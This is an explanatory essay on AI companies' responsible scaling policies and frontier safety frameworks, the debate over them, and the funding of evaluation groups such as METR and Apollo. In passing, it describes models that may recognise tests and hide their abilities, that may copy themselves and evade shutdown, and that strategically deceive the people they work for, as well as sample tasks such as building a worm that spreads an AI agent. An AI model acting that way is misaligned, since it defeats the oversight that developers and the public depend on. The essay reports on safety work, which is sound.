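Many of the critics disliked the name "responsible scaling" because it implied that a company could responsibly make its models ever larger and would normally do so, which was the point in dispute. Joe Collman compared it to a "responsible fishing policy", which nobody would expect to end fishing. Campos preferred "voluntary safety commitments", with a notice at the top of each policy that governments should not copy it into law. Habryka suggested "conditional pause commitments", and Greenblatt agreed that this was better, although it left out the safeguards. OpenAI was already calling its planned document a "risk-informed development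 policy", on the grounds that capabilities can jump without much increase in scale.

Karnofsky said it felt wrong to fight an improvement because others might mistake it for a solution. In later replies, he recommended accepting the improvement while still arguing that it was not enough, since coalitions are hard to build if people oppose every step that falls short of the best achievable result. A commenter objected that the critics wanted stronger action from governments, not the status quo, so the company policies should be compared with that action.

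The defenders made some concessions about how they had presented the idea. Karnofsky agreed that early statements should have stressed the need for regulation, and leaned towards agreeing that another name would be better. METR had originally opened its proposal by calling the policies one of the most promising paths for reducing the risk of major catastrophes, but revised the text to say that it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient. Christiano's *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* also said they were no substitute for regulation. But Wasil worried that officials who heard Christiano's estimate of a tenfold reduction in risk would conclude that the plan was good enough, and a commenter under Christiano's post called the estimate "wild".

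Hubinger and Campos disagreed most about whether there would be time to strengthen a weak first law. Hubinger argued that an early political win would bring influence that made the next one easier, and he expected many more opportunities to regulate as AI's economic importance grew. Campos expected the risk to rise before governments could revise the law. Later legislation would partly test these views. Laws that went well beyond the company policies would support Hubinger, while laws that copied the policies, or officials who cited them as a reason not to legislate, would support the critics.

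### The burden of proof

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the pause letter, objected to letting developers continue until a test suggested danger. In a comment on Hubinger's post, he said that a pause should end only when developers had shown outside authorities that going further was safe, and that they might never be able to show this. A company that pauses until it is satisfied with its own safeguards still faces the competition that made it hurry.

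Some critics questioned whether the tests would catch every danger. David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher, disputed Hubinger's claim that developers could already test reliably for dangerous abilities, arguing that new techniques and tools keep improving what existing models can do. Collman wanted strong evidence that there were no catastrophic problems the testers had not thought of. Habryka thought it might be possible to recognise danger in a system picked at random, but much harder in one that a company had spent billions of dollars adapting to pass the test.

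Another commenter worried that the demand for concrete tests would lead researchers to measure what was easy. The commenter had seen this in neuroscience, where researchers recorded reaction times and brain activity as people looked at varying numbers of green blocks, and described the results as findings about attention. Informally, the same researchers would admit that they had little idea what attention was. A long list of passed safety tests could create a similar false impression of knowledge.

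Hubinger conceded to Krueger that his original statement was probably too strong. He still thought the problem manageable, because better tools had so far added less capability than larger models had. A company could also keep its strongest model in-house or give it only to partners whose tools it could test. For models capable of taking over, his plan already shifted the burden to developers, who would have to prove that they understood the model. Greenblatt thought this requirement would be close to a ban, because developers were unlikely to meet it within five years.

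Other defenders said that requiring a company to test for danger already put some of the burden on it. Karnofsky asked how much proof the critics wanted. If a developer had to rule out that someone would steal its model and later make it dangerous with techniques not yet invented, he argued, the demand amounted to an immediate pause, because no one knew how to do that. He thought a lower standard of proof was compatible with the company policies. The difference between the two sides would be clearest when a test could neither find a danger nor rule one out. A developer that treated the model as dangerous in that case would be carrying the burden of proof, as Aguirre wanted.

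### Public support for a pause

Geoffrey Miller, a psychologist, disputed the political judgement behind the compromise. He told Karnofsky that recent surveys suggested considerable public support for a strictly enforced global pause. He also thought campaigners relied too much on regulation, and argued that if the public came to see AI development as reckless, the stigma could drive away staff, funders and suppliers. AI companies employed only a few thousand people on this work, he said, and most successful moral campaigns had begun with an informal backlash.

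Wasil added that the compromise had made more sense before prominent scientists joined the warnings, the British prime minister planned an AI summit, and US senators held hearings. Greg Colbourn, another commenter, rejected Hubinger's complaint that pause campaigners had no clear policy. He said they wanted companies to stop building bigger AI systems and could work out later whether and how to restart. He also asked whether Karnofsky's financial interests had influenced his preference for a compromise.

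Greenblatt thought the public might support a pause in training larger models, but not the pause Karnofsky had described, which would also cover chips. He argued that if the broader pause lasted more than ten years, it would probably destroy Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, and seriously damage TSMC, which manufactures them. Voters would then see large job losses and a fall in the stock market, he thought. Another commenter replied that the damage would depend on how the rule was designed, since chip companies might keep their position by developing hardware that let authorities monitor its use.

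Karnofsky did not want his caution to hold back a stronger measure if it had more support than he thought, and he said that at least someone should be campaigning for a pause. Other defenders were less sympathetic to a pause. Amodei said in a podcast interview that October that neither an indefinite pause nor a fixed one made much sense to him, and he praised Anthropic's policy for slowing work only where absolutely necessary. Hubinger said he would rather rely on rigorous technical standards than on the median voter's judgement of whether further scaling was safe.

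More surveys of the same kind could not settle this, because Greenblatt already accepted that the public might favour a pause in principle. A better test would be whether people still supported a pause after learning its downsides, and whether politicians won or lost votes by backing one.

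## How companies wrote their commitments, 2023 to 2024

Anthropic (2023) published the first version of its policy on 19 September 2023. While critics and defenders argued about it, other companies wrote their own. OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* in December, and Google DeepMind (2024) published its Frontier Safety Framework the following May. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) took effect that October and replaced the first version. People in the field call these documents frontier safety frameworks.

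All three companies included a threshold close to Karnofsky's weapons example. They differed more in what they promised to do if their safeguards were not ready.

| Framework | Threshold for weapons | Safeguards | Halting | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | The model substantially increases the risk of catastrophic misuse, compared with search engines and textbooks | Non-state attackers are unlikely to steal the weights; experts fail to get dangerous help from the released model | Pause training or delay release whenever safeguards fall behind | A Responsible Scaling Officer oversees compliance; the board approves changes to the policy |
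| OpenAI, December 2023 | "High": the model helps anyone with basic training in a relevant field to create a weapon, or an expert to develop a new kind of threat | Stronger security by the time a model reaches "high"; measures that cut the risk to "medium" before release | No release above "medium" and no further development above "high", both scored after safeguards | The board can see reports and decisions; in the 2025 version, the chief executive or a delegate decides |
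| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | The model significantly helps a non-expert to develop known biological threats | Graded security and deployment measures, which the company chooses case by case | Put release or development on hold, or add further protocols | The company; the 2025 version mentions an "appropriate governance function" |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | The model significantly helps people with a basic technical background to make or obtain weapons and use them | Protection against theft by most attackers and against persistent attempts at misuse | Use interim measures; if those fail, withdraw the model or delete its weights, and pause training of comparable models | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |

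In an issue brief, the Frontier Model Forum describes this convergence on help for non-experts as an emerging consensus. But none of the companies gave a probability that a non-expert would succeed, such as the 10 percent Karnofsky suggested.

Axios, in *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023), reported that OpenAI would rate each type of risk from low to critical, both before and after adding safeguards. A model with a "high" ability to help with weapons could go on sale if safeguards brought the remaining risk down to "medium". As Karnofsky notes, OpenAI said that restricting a model to trusted parties could count as such a safeguard. Development had to stop only if the risk was still "critical" after safeguards. A model would be rated "critical" if, for example, it could help anyone create a known weapon without any training.

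In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was very happy that the framework existed, but thought it was vague in several places and set its "critical" thresholds too high. He also thought it would work only if OpenAI honoured its spirit and did not game the measurements.

Google DeepMind left itself more discretion. It called its thresholds Critical Capability Levels and listed possible safeguards, but planned to match safeguards to thresholds in a later version. If a model reached a warning level before safeguards were ready, the company could halt work or take other steps, such as running more precise tests, to keep the model from crossing the real threshold unprotected. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) described the framework as exploratory and said the company aimed to implement it fully by early 2025.

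### AI Safety Levels

Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels on the US biosafety levels, which set the precautions a laboratory must take with dangerous organisms. ASL-1 covered systems that obviously posed no risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program. Anthropic put its models of the time at ASL-2. These models could sometimes give weapons-related information that a search engine could not, but too unreliably for it to be useful. ASL-3 was the first level to require major new safeguards.

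Each level had separate measures for possessing a model and for letting anyone use it. Because a thief could remove a model's refusal training, Anthropic assessed what the model could do without it, using the best available techniques for drawing out its abilities, including extra training at up to 1 percent of the original training cost. The company could release an ASL-3 model only if leading experts had tried to extract dangerous help from it, probably for dozens of hours per subject, and failed.

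Anthropic set a numerical test for autonomous operation, one of the two ASL-3 dangers. It listed five sample tasks that would each take a human expert roughly two to eight hours. One was to build a worm that spread copies of an AI agent to poorly protected computers. Another was to set up a fake version of Anthropic's service at a misspelled web address and collect customers' access keys. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts, with about $1,000 of computation per attempt. It met the threshold if it passed half the tasks. Anthropic chose these low requirements to leave a safety buffer.

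The weapons threshold had no such score. Anthropic planned to work out with biosecurity experts which attacks to worry about, which model abilities would make them more likely, and which tests would detect those abilities. It acknowledged that experts disagreed at every stage. When it tested its Claude 3 models in 2024, the company still had difficulty defining a strict pass mark. According to Karnofsky's notes, it instead set a low bar, and a model that cleared it would prompt discussion with experts and a review of the transcripts. In a trial, Claude 3 without safeguards gave people what Anthropic considered a minor improvement in accuracy over internet search alone, and the model stayed below the bar.

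Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because no such models existed, and it expected any definition written in 2023 to look wrong soon. It compared the task to "building the airplane while flying it". A biosafety committee, by contrast, can study the pathogens it is writing rules for. Tests for these levels also looked harder to design, because a sufficiently capable model might recognise a test and hide its abilities, and nobody knew how to predict what many copies of a model could do together.

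Anthropic published a guess about what ASL-4 models could do and what safeguards they would need. Such a model might be the main source of national security risk in an area such as cyberattacks, might greatly help a malicious AI project, or might be able to copy itself and avoid shutdown indefinitely unless people made a focused effort to stop it. The safeguards might include security beyond that of the strongest technology companies, outside audits, and positive evidence that the model would not try to undermine its developer's controls.

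Anthropic had good reasons to wait before defining ASL-4, but waiting created a timing problem. The company thought its ASL-3 requirements might begin to matter within a year or two, and that ASL-4 security would probably take new research and several years of planning. If it defined ASL-4 only when it reached ASL-3, it might have a model that needed ASL-4 security long before that security was ready. Its promise to pause was meant to cover that gap, so a pause could last for years.

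OpenAI had a similar gap at its "critical" level. The 2025 version of its framework required the company to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. By then Anthropic had also defined some higher thresholds, including one for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons programme.

### Anthropic's 2024 revision

In October 2024, Anthropic redefined the levels as sets of safeguards rather than kinds of model, so that one dangerous ability could require stronger security without requiring every other measure. The new weapons threshold described the user more specifically, as someone with a basic scientific education, funding and up to a year. Testers were to compare what that person could do with the model against what they could do with the online resources of 2023. Anthropic still did not know exactly where to set the threshold. It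 kept a confidential list of worrying abilities, which it planned to share with government AI safety institutes and the Frontier Model Forum.

The most important improvement was that Anthropic now had to make a positive case that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold, even allowing for foreseeable improvements after training. If it could not, it would treat the model as having crossed the threshold. This partly met Anthony Aguirre's request from the previous autumn and led to stronger safeguards in 2025. However, Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer would judge whether the case was good enough.

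Other changes gave the company more freedom. Anthropic dropped its fixed tests, the sixfold safety buffer and the 1 percent rule, saying that testing methods changed quickly and the science could not support such precise figures. It let improvements after training accumulate for six months instead of three before a full reassessment, because frequent testing had left its teams too little time to do the work well. It also stopped treating autonomous operation as a reason to move to ASL-3, saying it no longer believed that these abilities, at the level it had first chosen, justified the stronger safeguards. A model that could perform a wide range of the two-to-eight-hour tasks would now prompt more tests and faster preparation. Anthropic added a threshold for models that could do the work of a junior Anthropic researcher or dramatically speed up AI progress.

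Both sides of the 2023 argument could find support in this change. Anthropic had clearly learned from a year of testing, as defenders had hoped, but it had also removed a trigger it would otherwise have had to act on, as critics had feared. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company changed a threshold because it was mistaken or because it was becoming inconvenient.

The revision also made a pause less likely. In 2023 Anthropic had promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to stop training. In 2024 it dropped that promise and committed only to preparing staff and others inside the company for a possible pause. If the ASL-3 safeguards were late, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve quicker substitutes with the same level of assurance, such as blocking certain answers or keeping the weights on an isolated network. Anthropic expected that it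 would rarely need more drastic measures.

### The escape clause

Under METR's 2023 wording for the escape clause, a company had to admit that the work was no longer safe and try other options first, including intensive campaigning for regulation. If it then went ahead, it also had to work with governments on immediate limits that would apply to every developer, itself included.

In the admission, the company had to say that AI systems, including its own, posed a catastrophic risk now, not only that future systems might. It also had to accept responsibility for the decision to proceed. Few companies would want to say this to regulators and customers unless they meant it, and a government that heard it would have a strong reason to intervene.

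Karnofsky's one-sentence version from 2024 was looser, since it depended only on how close a rival outside the rules was to building more capable models. A company that was losing its lead could use it without showing that the rival's model was dangerous. Karnofsky also did not mention an admission in that sentence, although he reproduced METR's stricter wording in a note. He hoped the situation was not imminent, since the few companies likely to build the next generation of leading models had shown interest in if-then commitments.

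Anthropic's first exception applied only in an extreme emergency, in which a "clearly bad actor", such as a rogue state, was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help prevent it. An ordinary competitor with weak safeguards would not have triggered it. In such an emergency, Anthropic might loosen its restrictions substantially, but only in consultation with governments, and it would make its case in public as far as possible.

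The 2024 version could apply to an ordinary competitor. Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world. It reasoned that its own contribution to the danger would then be small. If it did so, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI, including its own systems, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate. The 2024 version kept part of METR's admission but no longer required Anthropic to exhaust the alternatives first.

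Anthropic's reasoning about competitors also changed. In a 2023 footnote on measuring risk, it had refused to count other companies' models as part of the background danger, because doing so would encourage a race to the bottom. It wrote that if a rival's model posed a catastrophic risk, that did not make it acceptable for Anthropic's to do so. The 2024 policy still measured weapons risk against the world of 2023, so rivals could not shift that baseline, but they could now give Anthropic a reason to weaken its safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

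A company can also make its ordinary standard depend on what its rivals do, so that it needs no exception to match them. Under the 2025 version of its framework, Google DeepMind could judge its security adequate if it matched the security around other models with similar capabilities or risks. The company recommended much stronger security for models that could automate the work of Google's AI researchers, but stressed that the whole field would have to adopt it. This is reasonable, since protecting one company's weights does little good if an equally capable model is easy to steal elsewhere. But a company with such a rule can lower its security to its rivals' level without telling anyone that its work has become unsafe.

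### The Seoul commitments

At an international AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Three of them, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, already had detailed policies, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). The rest promised to publish frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

Each signatory agreed to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be "intolerable" unless adequately reduced, and to explain how it chose them. It would check how close its models were to those thresholds, describe the safeguards that would keep the risk below them, and set out in advance what it would do if a model exceeded one. "In the extreme", the companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if no safeguards could keep the risk below the threshold.

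On paper, this was close to an if-then commitment from much of the industry, including companies that publish their models' weights, such as Meta and Mistral. But each company would choose its own thresholds, with input from governments only "as appropriate". The text also referred to risk thresholds, so a company could sign without naming any capability that would make it stop.

Companies rushed to publish their policies around the deadline. In March 2025, a month after the Paris summit, METR (2025) was already comparing policies from Nvidia, Cohere, xAI and the coding start-up Magic. By December, four more companies had signed, bringing the total to 20, and METR's latest comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), counted 12 published frameworks. At least eight signatories, including Mistral, therefore had no framework on METR's list ten months after the deadline.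 A higher count in late 2026 would be weaker evidence of voluntary adoption, because California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework.

### What the frameworks have in common

In December 2025, METR compared 12 frameworks, checking each for nine elements. The early adopters had all revised their texts by then, so METR's counts describe later versions than those in the table above.

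| Element | Frameworks that include it, out of 12 |
|---|---:|
| Safeguards for released models | 12 |
| Measures for internal or external accountability | 12 |
| A procedure for updating the policy | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| A timetable for evaluations | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Efforts to draw out a model's full ability in tests | 7 |

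Every company had written down how it would protect its released models and how it could change its policy. Fewer had specified the conditions under which they would stop, or committed to the thorough testing needed to know when those conditions were met. Six frameworks had all nine elements: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 (a technology company in Abu Dhabi) and Microsoft.

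METR recorded whether an element was present, which is a low bar. Microsoft promised fairly clearly to pause development and deployment if it found a risk it could not sufficiently reduce. METR also counted Nvidia as having conditions for halting development, because it referred to "mechanisms to pause development when necessary". Amazon promised not to release a model above its thresholds without adequate safeguards, but METR found no conditions under which Amazon would stop developing one.

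Meta promised to stop development if a model would "uniquely enable" one of its catastrophic scenarios and the company could not reduce the risk. Under that wording, a model that offered the same help as a rival's might not qualify. Meta would protect the weights of a qualifying model only as far as was technically feasible and "commercially practicable".

The measurements companies chose varied as much as their promises. Unlike most companies, xAI set numerical limits. It would release a model if the model answered fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and was dishonest less than half the time on a test of whether models lie under pressure. Outsiders can check such figures more easily than a judgement about "meaningful" assistance. But the figures measure how a model behaves with its safeguards in place, not what someone who stole its weights could do with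 them. The dishonesty limit was also very lenient.

Magic had a more direct if-then rule. Once its models scored above 50 percent on a public programming test, it would add a full set of dangerous-capability evaluations to its policy before going much further, and it would halt development if those evaluations were not ready. The trigger was cheap to measure and easy to verify, and it let a company not yet at the frontier put off the expensive tests until it needed them.

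### A published policy and a binding condition

A condition binds a company if it can force the company to give up something valuable, and the company cannot avoid this by reinterpreting the evidence or changing the rule. The first frameworks contained conditions, but the companies kept control of both the evidence and the rule. Anthropic's 2023 policy committed it to pause training if a model set off a warning and the company lacked the required safeguards, a commitment it called perhaps the most notable aspect of the policy. During the pause, Anthropic would examine whether the test had been too cautious. If it decided the test had been, it could design new tests, update the policy with its board's approval, and resume training.

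That procedure would be sensible if the test really was too cautious, but the people judging the test would work for a company that was losing money and time while they deliberated. OpenAI's 2025 framework is more explicit about who makes the final decision. The chief executive or a delegate may accept "any residual risks" and approve a release. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the company's April 2026 revision, welcomed the revision's stricter security but objected that the company still relied on its own judgement, with little accountability to outsiders.

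Anthropic accepted some outside scrutiny in 2024. It committed to telling the US government if a model needed more than ASL-2 protection, and to paying a third party roughly once a year to review whether it had followed its procedures, though not whether its decisions had been right. Staff could report breaches anonymously, and the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust would see the chief executive's decision before the company released a model. These measures made it harder to break the policy quietly, but nobody outside the company could stop a release.

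A promise that nobody can enforce may still change what a company does. Anthropic said that its security and safety teams had needed to hire much faster to have a reasonable chance of meeting the ASL-3 requirements in time, and it expected the security standard to occupy 5 to 10 percent of its employees. However, a company that wants to protect valuable trade secrets would do some of this work anyway.

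An earlier set of promises gives some idea of how companies behave when nobody checks. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on eight commitments that the White House had secured, most of them in 2023, based on what the companies had disclosed by the end of 2024. The average score was 54 percent, with OpenAI highest at 83 percent and Apple lowest at 13 percent. Companies averaged 17 percent on protecting model weights, which every if-then commitment about theft depends on, and 11 of them scored zero.

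These scores measure disclosure, so a company with excellent but secret security would score badly, and some of the signatories barely developed models. The White House had also created no way to monitor whether the companies kept their promises. But the lack of disclosure and monitoring was itself a weakness, because the public could not tell which companies were complying. Outsiders could at least read the safety frameworks and notice when a company changed them, as Anthropic did in October 2024 and again in 2026, when it gave up its promise to pause.

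## Why funding and staff went to evaluations

An if-then commitment needs someone to run the tests, and from 2022 philanthropists, governments and AI companies paid for new teams to do so. In 2026, people who had helped shape the field argued over how much of its money and talent had gone into this approach.

### Who did the testing

METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small theory group that Christiano ran. ARC hired Beth Barnes in 2022 and started ARC Evals to explore independent testing of leading models, according to METR announcements collected in Pulse Augur's *ARC Evals is now METR*. On 19 September 2023, the day Anthropic published its policy, the team announced that it would leave ARC. It renamed itself METR about two months later.

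ARC Evals started testing before it had settled on a political plan. On an early version of its home page, it said it was working with Anthropic and OpenAI, and that Christiano and Karnofsky were advisers. It was considering voluntary safety standards for companies, and perhaps certifying those that met them, but had not decided on either.

By November 2026, METR was describing its work on company policies in the past tense, saying on its website that it had "previously" prototyped a way for developers to match their safeguards to their models' measured capabilities, and that many developers had since adopted policies built on the idea. Its stated mission is to publish evidence about what advanced AI can do, what risks follow and how well mitigations work, "so the world can avoid catastrophic mistakes". It mainly studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents.

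Apollo Research opened in London in May 2023 with eight people. It wanted to detect models that appear to share their developers' goals but conceal different ones. In its launch announcement, Apollo divided its work between behavioural tests and interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, because it expected sufficiently capable models to fool any purely behavioural test.

After its first year, Apollo Research (2024) reported that it had grown from 7 to 15 full-time staff in about eight months. By then it was writing a responsible scaling policy for deceptive models, to show what an adequate response would be and what should trigger it. It was also advising an AI company on this part of the company's own policy.

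Britain and the United States both announced government institutes for testing AI around the time of the November 2023 summit. The British institute, UK AISI, hired Apollo to help build tests for deception, and METR and Apollo both joined the American institute's consortium. But the institutes also do work other than testing. In February 2026, UK AISI said new partners had helped bring total funding for its Alignment Project to £27 million. The project supports research on making AI systems do what people intend.

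AI companies also built teams to test their own models, and five of them (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon) ran pilot risk assessments with METR. Companies fund their internal teams themselves, so grant records do not include this spending.

### Grants and budgets

The largest grant came in October 2024. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $38 million for Canary, a collaboration between METR and the research institute RAND to develop and run tests for dangerous capabilities. About $17 million was for METR, which would focus on models' ability to act autonomously, while RAND worked mainly on misuse. The Audacious Project is a funding initiative housed at the nonprofit TED that brings together donors such as the Gates Foundation and MacKenzie Scott.

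According to its tax filing, reproduced in ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, METR took in $13.6 million and spent $8.2 million in 2024. At that rate of spending, METR's share of the Canary money would last about two years. Donations made up 99.7 percent of revenue, and METR reported no income from services. It does not accept funding from AI companies, although they give it free use of their models.

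Apollo started with less, and estimated at its launch that it was $1.4 million short for the first year. Open Philanthropy, one of the largest funders of AI safety work, gave it a start-up grant of slightly more than that in June 2023 (*Apollo Research*) and later almost $2.2 million more (*Apollo Research General Support*).

Open Philanthropy also paid for tests not directly tied to a capability threshold. It invited proposals for benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) that would measure how close AI agents were to doing consequential real-world work. One grant, listed in Good Ventures' *Center for Open Science*, paid for a benchmark of how well models can evaluate, replicate and conduct scientific research. Another went to Princeton University for a software engineering benchmark. The forum post *Thoughts on these $1M and $500k AI safety grants* objected that at least two recipients were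 developing agents, so safety money was helping to make AI more capable.

| Recipient | Funder | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---:|---|
| METR and RAND (Canary) | Audacious Project | about $38 million | Tests for dangerous capabilities |
| Apollo Research | Open Philanthropy | $1.54 million | Start-up costs |
| Apollo Research | Open Philanthropy | $2.18 million | General support |
| Center for Open Science | Open Philanthropy | $1.70 million | Benchmark for scientific research |
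| Princeton University | Open Philanthropy | $1.05 million | Benchmark for software engineering |

Canary accounts for about 85 percent of the $44 million in the table. These grants are only part of what philanthropists spent on evaluations, since METR and Apollo both had many other donors.

Both nonprofits found it hard to grow. By May 2024 Apollo had raised money from seven philanthropic sources and won two commercial contracts, but its leaders had spent much more time on fundraising than they expected. Some people it wanted to hire or keep took jobs in industry because Apollo could not match the salaries or make firm offers quickly enough. Barnes described a similar problem at METR in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*. METR needed staff who could judge companies' increasingly complex safety arguments, but those people might otherwise work at the companies themselves, where pay was rising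 very fast.

### Why the plan was attractive

In April 2026, Lawrence Chan, a safety researcher at METR, described "the plan" for AI safety as he had understood it in mid-2024. It had three steps:

1. Buy time, mainly through voluntary conditional commitments and agreed red lines.
2. Build AI systems strong enough to speed up research, and find ways to get useful work from them safely.
3. Use that work to solve the technical and political problems of much more powerful AI.

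Evaluations belonged mainly to the first step. Chan thought they would help build political will, and companies could not implement conditional commitments without them. He thought the AI safety community had largely carried out the plan, which also involved investing heavily in Anthropic as a place to do research and pioneer voluntary commitments.

A commenter replying to Chan called this "the Constellation Plan", after a research centre in Berkeley where many AI safety groups work, and said it was not the whole field's plan. The commenter added that Lightcone, the organisation that runs LessWrong, had put much of its effort into keeping other plans possible. People close to Constellation may therefore overestimate how many others shared their strategy.

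The plan suited funders as well as researchers, because funders could support evaluations without deciding whether AI development should slow down. ARC Evals had said it wanted to assess risks accurately rather than advocate "faster" or "slower" progress, so a donor who doubted the danger could still fund an assessment. This neutrality probably helped Canary with the Audacious Project, which supported it in the same year as Food4Education and the Great Barrier Reef Foundation. A campaign for strict limits on AI would have required those donors to take a side in a political dispute.

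Evaluations also suited people with technical training. An evaluator gives a model a task and some tools, watches where it fails, changes the setup and tries again. This is much closer to ordinary machine-learning work than drafting or lobbying for a liability law. Apollo said its agenda was limited mainly by engineering and hands-on research capacity, and that new employees could usually contribute to its main projects within a week or two. It also published a starter guide and mentored newcomers. METR hired some of its researchers straight from university.

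Companies had reasons to cooperate too. Testing gave them useful information about their own products and required little of them unless a result called for a response. Anthropic's policy also gave other companies a model to copy, and GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* counts 11 that adopted similar frameworks. Cooperation gave evaluators access to models but made them partly dependent on the companies they were assessing. Barnes acknowledged that free access created a conflicting incentive for METR. METR used to accept donations from some company employees, within limits, but now refuses money from anyone who works at a frontier AI company.

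Conditional commitments, in turn, gave evaluators a clear target. A score for autonomy or deception is more useful if someone has said in advance which score should change a company's behaviour. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the point of focusing on organisations such as METR and Apollo was that their tests could supply the "if" that triggered a "then".

Finally, the work would be useful even if companies and governments never accepted the commitments. Apollo's launch announcement listed several ways its work might help, including research that other groups could use, audits, advice to governments and public demonstrations of dangerous behaviour. Apollo hoped the demonstrations would shift the burden of proof to AI companies. It also promised that if its tools proved inadequate for auditing, it would say so publicly and argue against developing potentially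 dangerous models.

Apollo soon had an example of a demonstration whose value didn't depend on any company's promises. For the November 2023 summit, it showed that a language model under pressure could strategically deceive the people it was working for. The BBC and Bloomberg reported the result, and the chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission referred to it in a speech.

Both organisations later relied more on these other uses. METR reviewed Anthropic's reports on the risk of its models sabotaging the company's work, in October 2025 and March 2026. *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) still put evaluation campaigns at the centre of Apollo Research's work on scheming (a model covertly pursuing its own goals). But Apollo Research was also building Watcher, a product that monitors coding agents as they work.

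### The dispute over scale

In the discussion under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* in early 2026, Oliver Habryka made the strongest claim about the plan's share of resources. He said the choice of conditional commitments over direct regulation had affected where people in AI safety worked more than any other decision. METR, Apollo and evaluations in general, he said, became the most popular and prestigious thing to work on. He considered the effort a huge waste of resources.

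One commenter replied that Habryka was overstating the proportion, since many people had worked on understanding and reducing misalignment instead. Habryka then estimated that around 60 percent of talent and funding had moved to plans of this kind. He gave this figure as an impression and seems to have left out people working at AI companies.

Karnofsky disagreed. He said the emphasis on evaluations was older than the idea of if-then commitments. He thought evaluations had attracted more resources at almost every point because they had benefits that did not depend on the commitments. He also doubted that most people in AI safety worked on either.

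Habryka accepted that METR's interest in evaluations came first, but he remembered evaluations and company scaling policies becoming fashionable at about the same time, because the arguments for the two were closely linked. He had helped evaluate grants to METR and Apollo and had talked to people thinking of joining them, and the case for the policies had seemed central in those conversations. He thought the other uses of evaluations had also influenced people, and he was glad they had considered what would happen if the main plan failed.

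The dates support Karnofsky's order of events. ARC Evals was testing models while it was still unsure about proposing standards, and Apollo's launch announcement, published months before the first company policy, does not mention if-then commitments. But the gap was short. Painter said METR formulated its first request to companies in early 2023, and the Canary money arrived about a year after Anthropic adopted its policy. Apollo's work on its own scaling policy also shows that if-then commitments shaped the work of an existing evaluation group.

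The order of events does not show why people joined or gave money. When METR announced the Canary grant, it said the grant would help decision-makers understand and mitigate the risks of particular models, which fits either account. Habryka's evidence about motives comes from private conversations, so outsiders cannot check it. Grant evaluations written at the time would be better evidence, especially if they showed whether funders would have paid for the same tests had there been no prospect of companies acting on the results.

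In the same discussion, Barnes described METR's purpose as keeping AI catastrophe from taking the world by surprise. She said this had been fairly constant, though she might have emphasised conditional commitments more in the past. She did emphasise them in her 2023 argument for safety standards.

Barnes also said that METR had taken few experienced people from other safety work. She estimated that only around two or three of its employees had held full-time technical AI safety jobs before they joined. Another commenter named 14 employees, including Barnes, and said they had long been involved in the field and would probably have worked on something related if METR had not existed. Barnes replied that several of them had come from university, grantmaking or policy. She said she could name 30 people at Anthropic with years of experience in technical safety, though she expected to be wrong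 about one or two.

The two commenters had different kinds of staff in mind. If the scarce people are experienced technical researchers, METR took few of them, at least until early 2026. (By November, its technical staff included Ryan Greenblatt, one of the participants in the 2023 debate.) But Habryka said he had never meant to limit his claim to technical researchers, and considered people with general, entrepreneurial or communications skills more valuable. He agreed that Anthropic and OpenAI had absorbed more talent than METR, and said many people had gone to those companies to work on scaling policies.

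Any estimate for the whole field depends heavily on Anthropic. Habryka first claimed that most safety work there in 2024 and 2025 was oriented around its Responsible Scaling Policy, and that almost half of the field's safety talent worked at the company. Karnofsky said that this did not sound "remotely right", because the policy had helped organise much of the work but was not the reason for it. Habryka conceded that he had overstated the share and lowered it to something like 15 to 20 percent of the work at Anthropic.

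That concession makes 60 percent implausible as a figure for the whole field. If half of the field's talent was at Anthropic and the policy accounted for 20 percent of their work, Anthropic contributed 10 percentage points. The total could reach 60 percent only if everyone outside Anthropic worked on the plan. If 60 percent is right for people outside Anthropic, the total is about 40 percent, which would still be a very large share for one strategy.

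Judging by staff numbers, METR and Apollo probably made up only a small part of this. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the field grew from about 400 full-time workers in 2022 to 1,100 in 2025, of whom 600 did technical work. Even if the two had employed 100 people between them, that would have been about 9 percent of the 2025 total. Any estimate near 40 or 60 percent must therefore include many people at companies, government institutes and policy groups, and it depends on how much of their work would have happened without if-then commitments.

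Similarly, grants for evaluations did not necessarily take money from other AI safety work. Open Philanthropy made its grants from a programme for AI risk, so it could have given the same money to another approach. But the Audacious Project's donors were choosing among causes as varied as school meals and coral reefs, so without Canary, most of the $38 million might never have gone to AI safety.

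## What legislators adopted instead, 2024 to 2026

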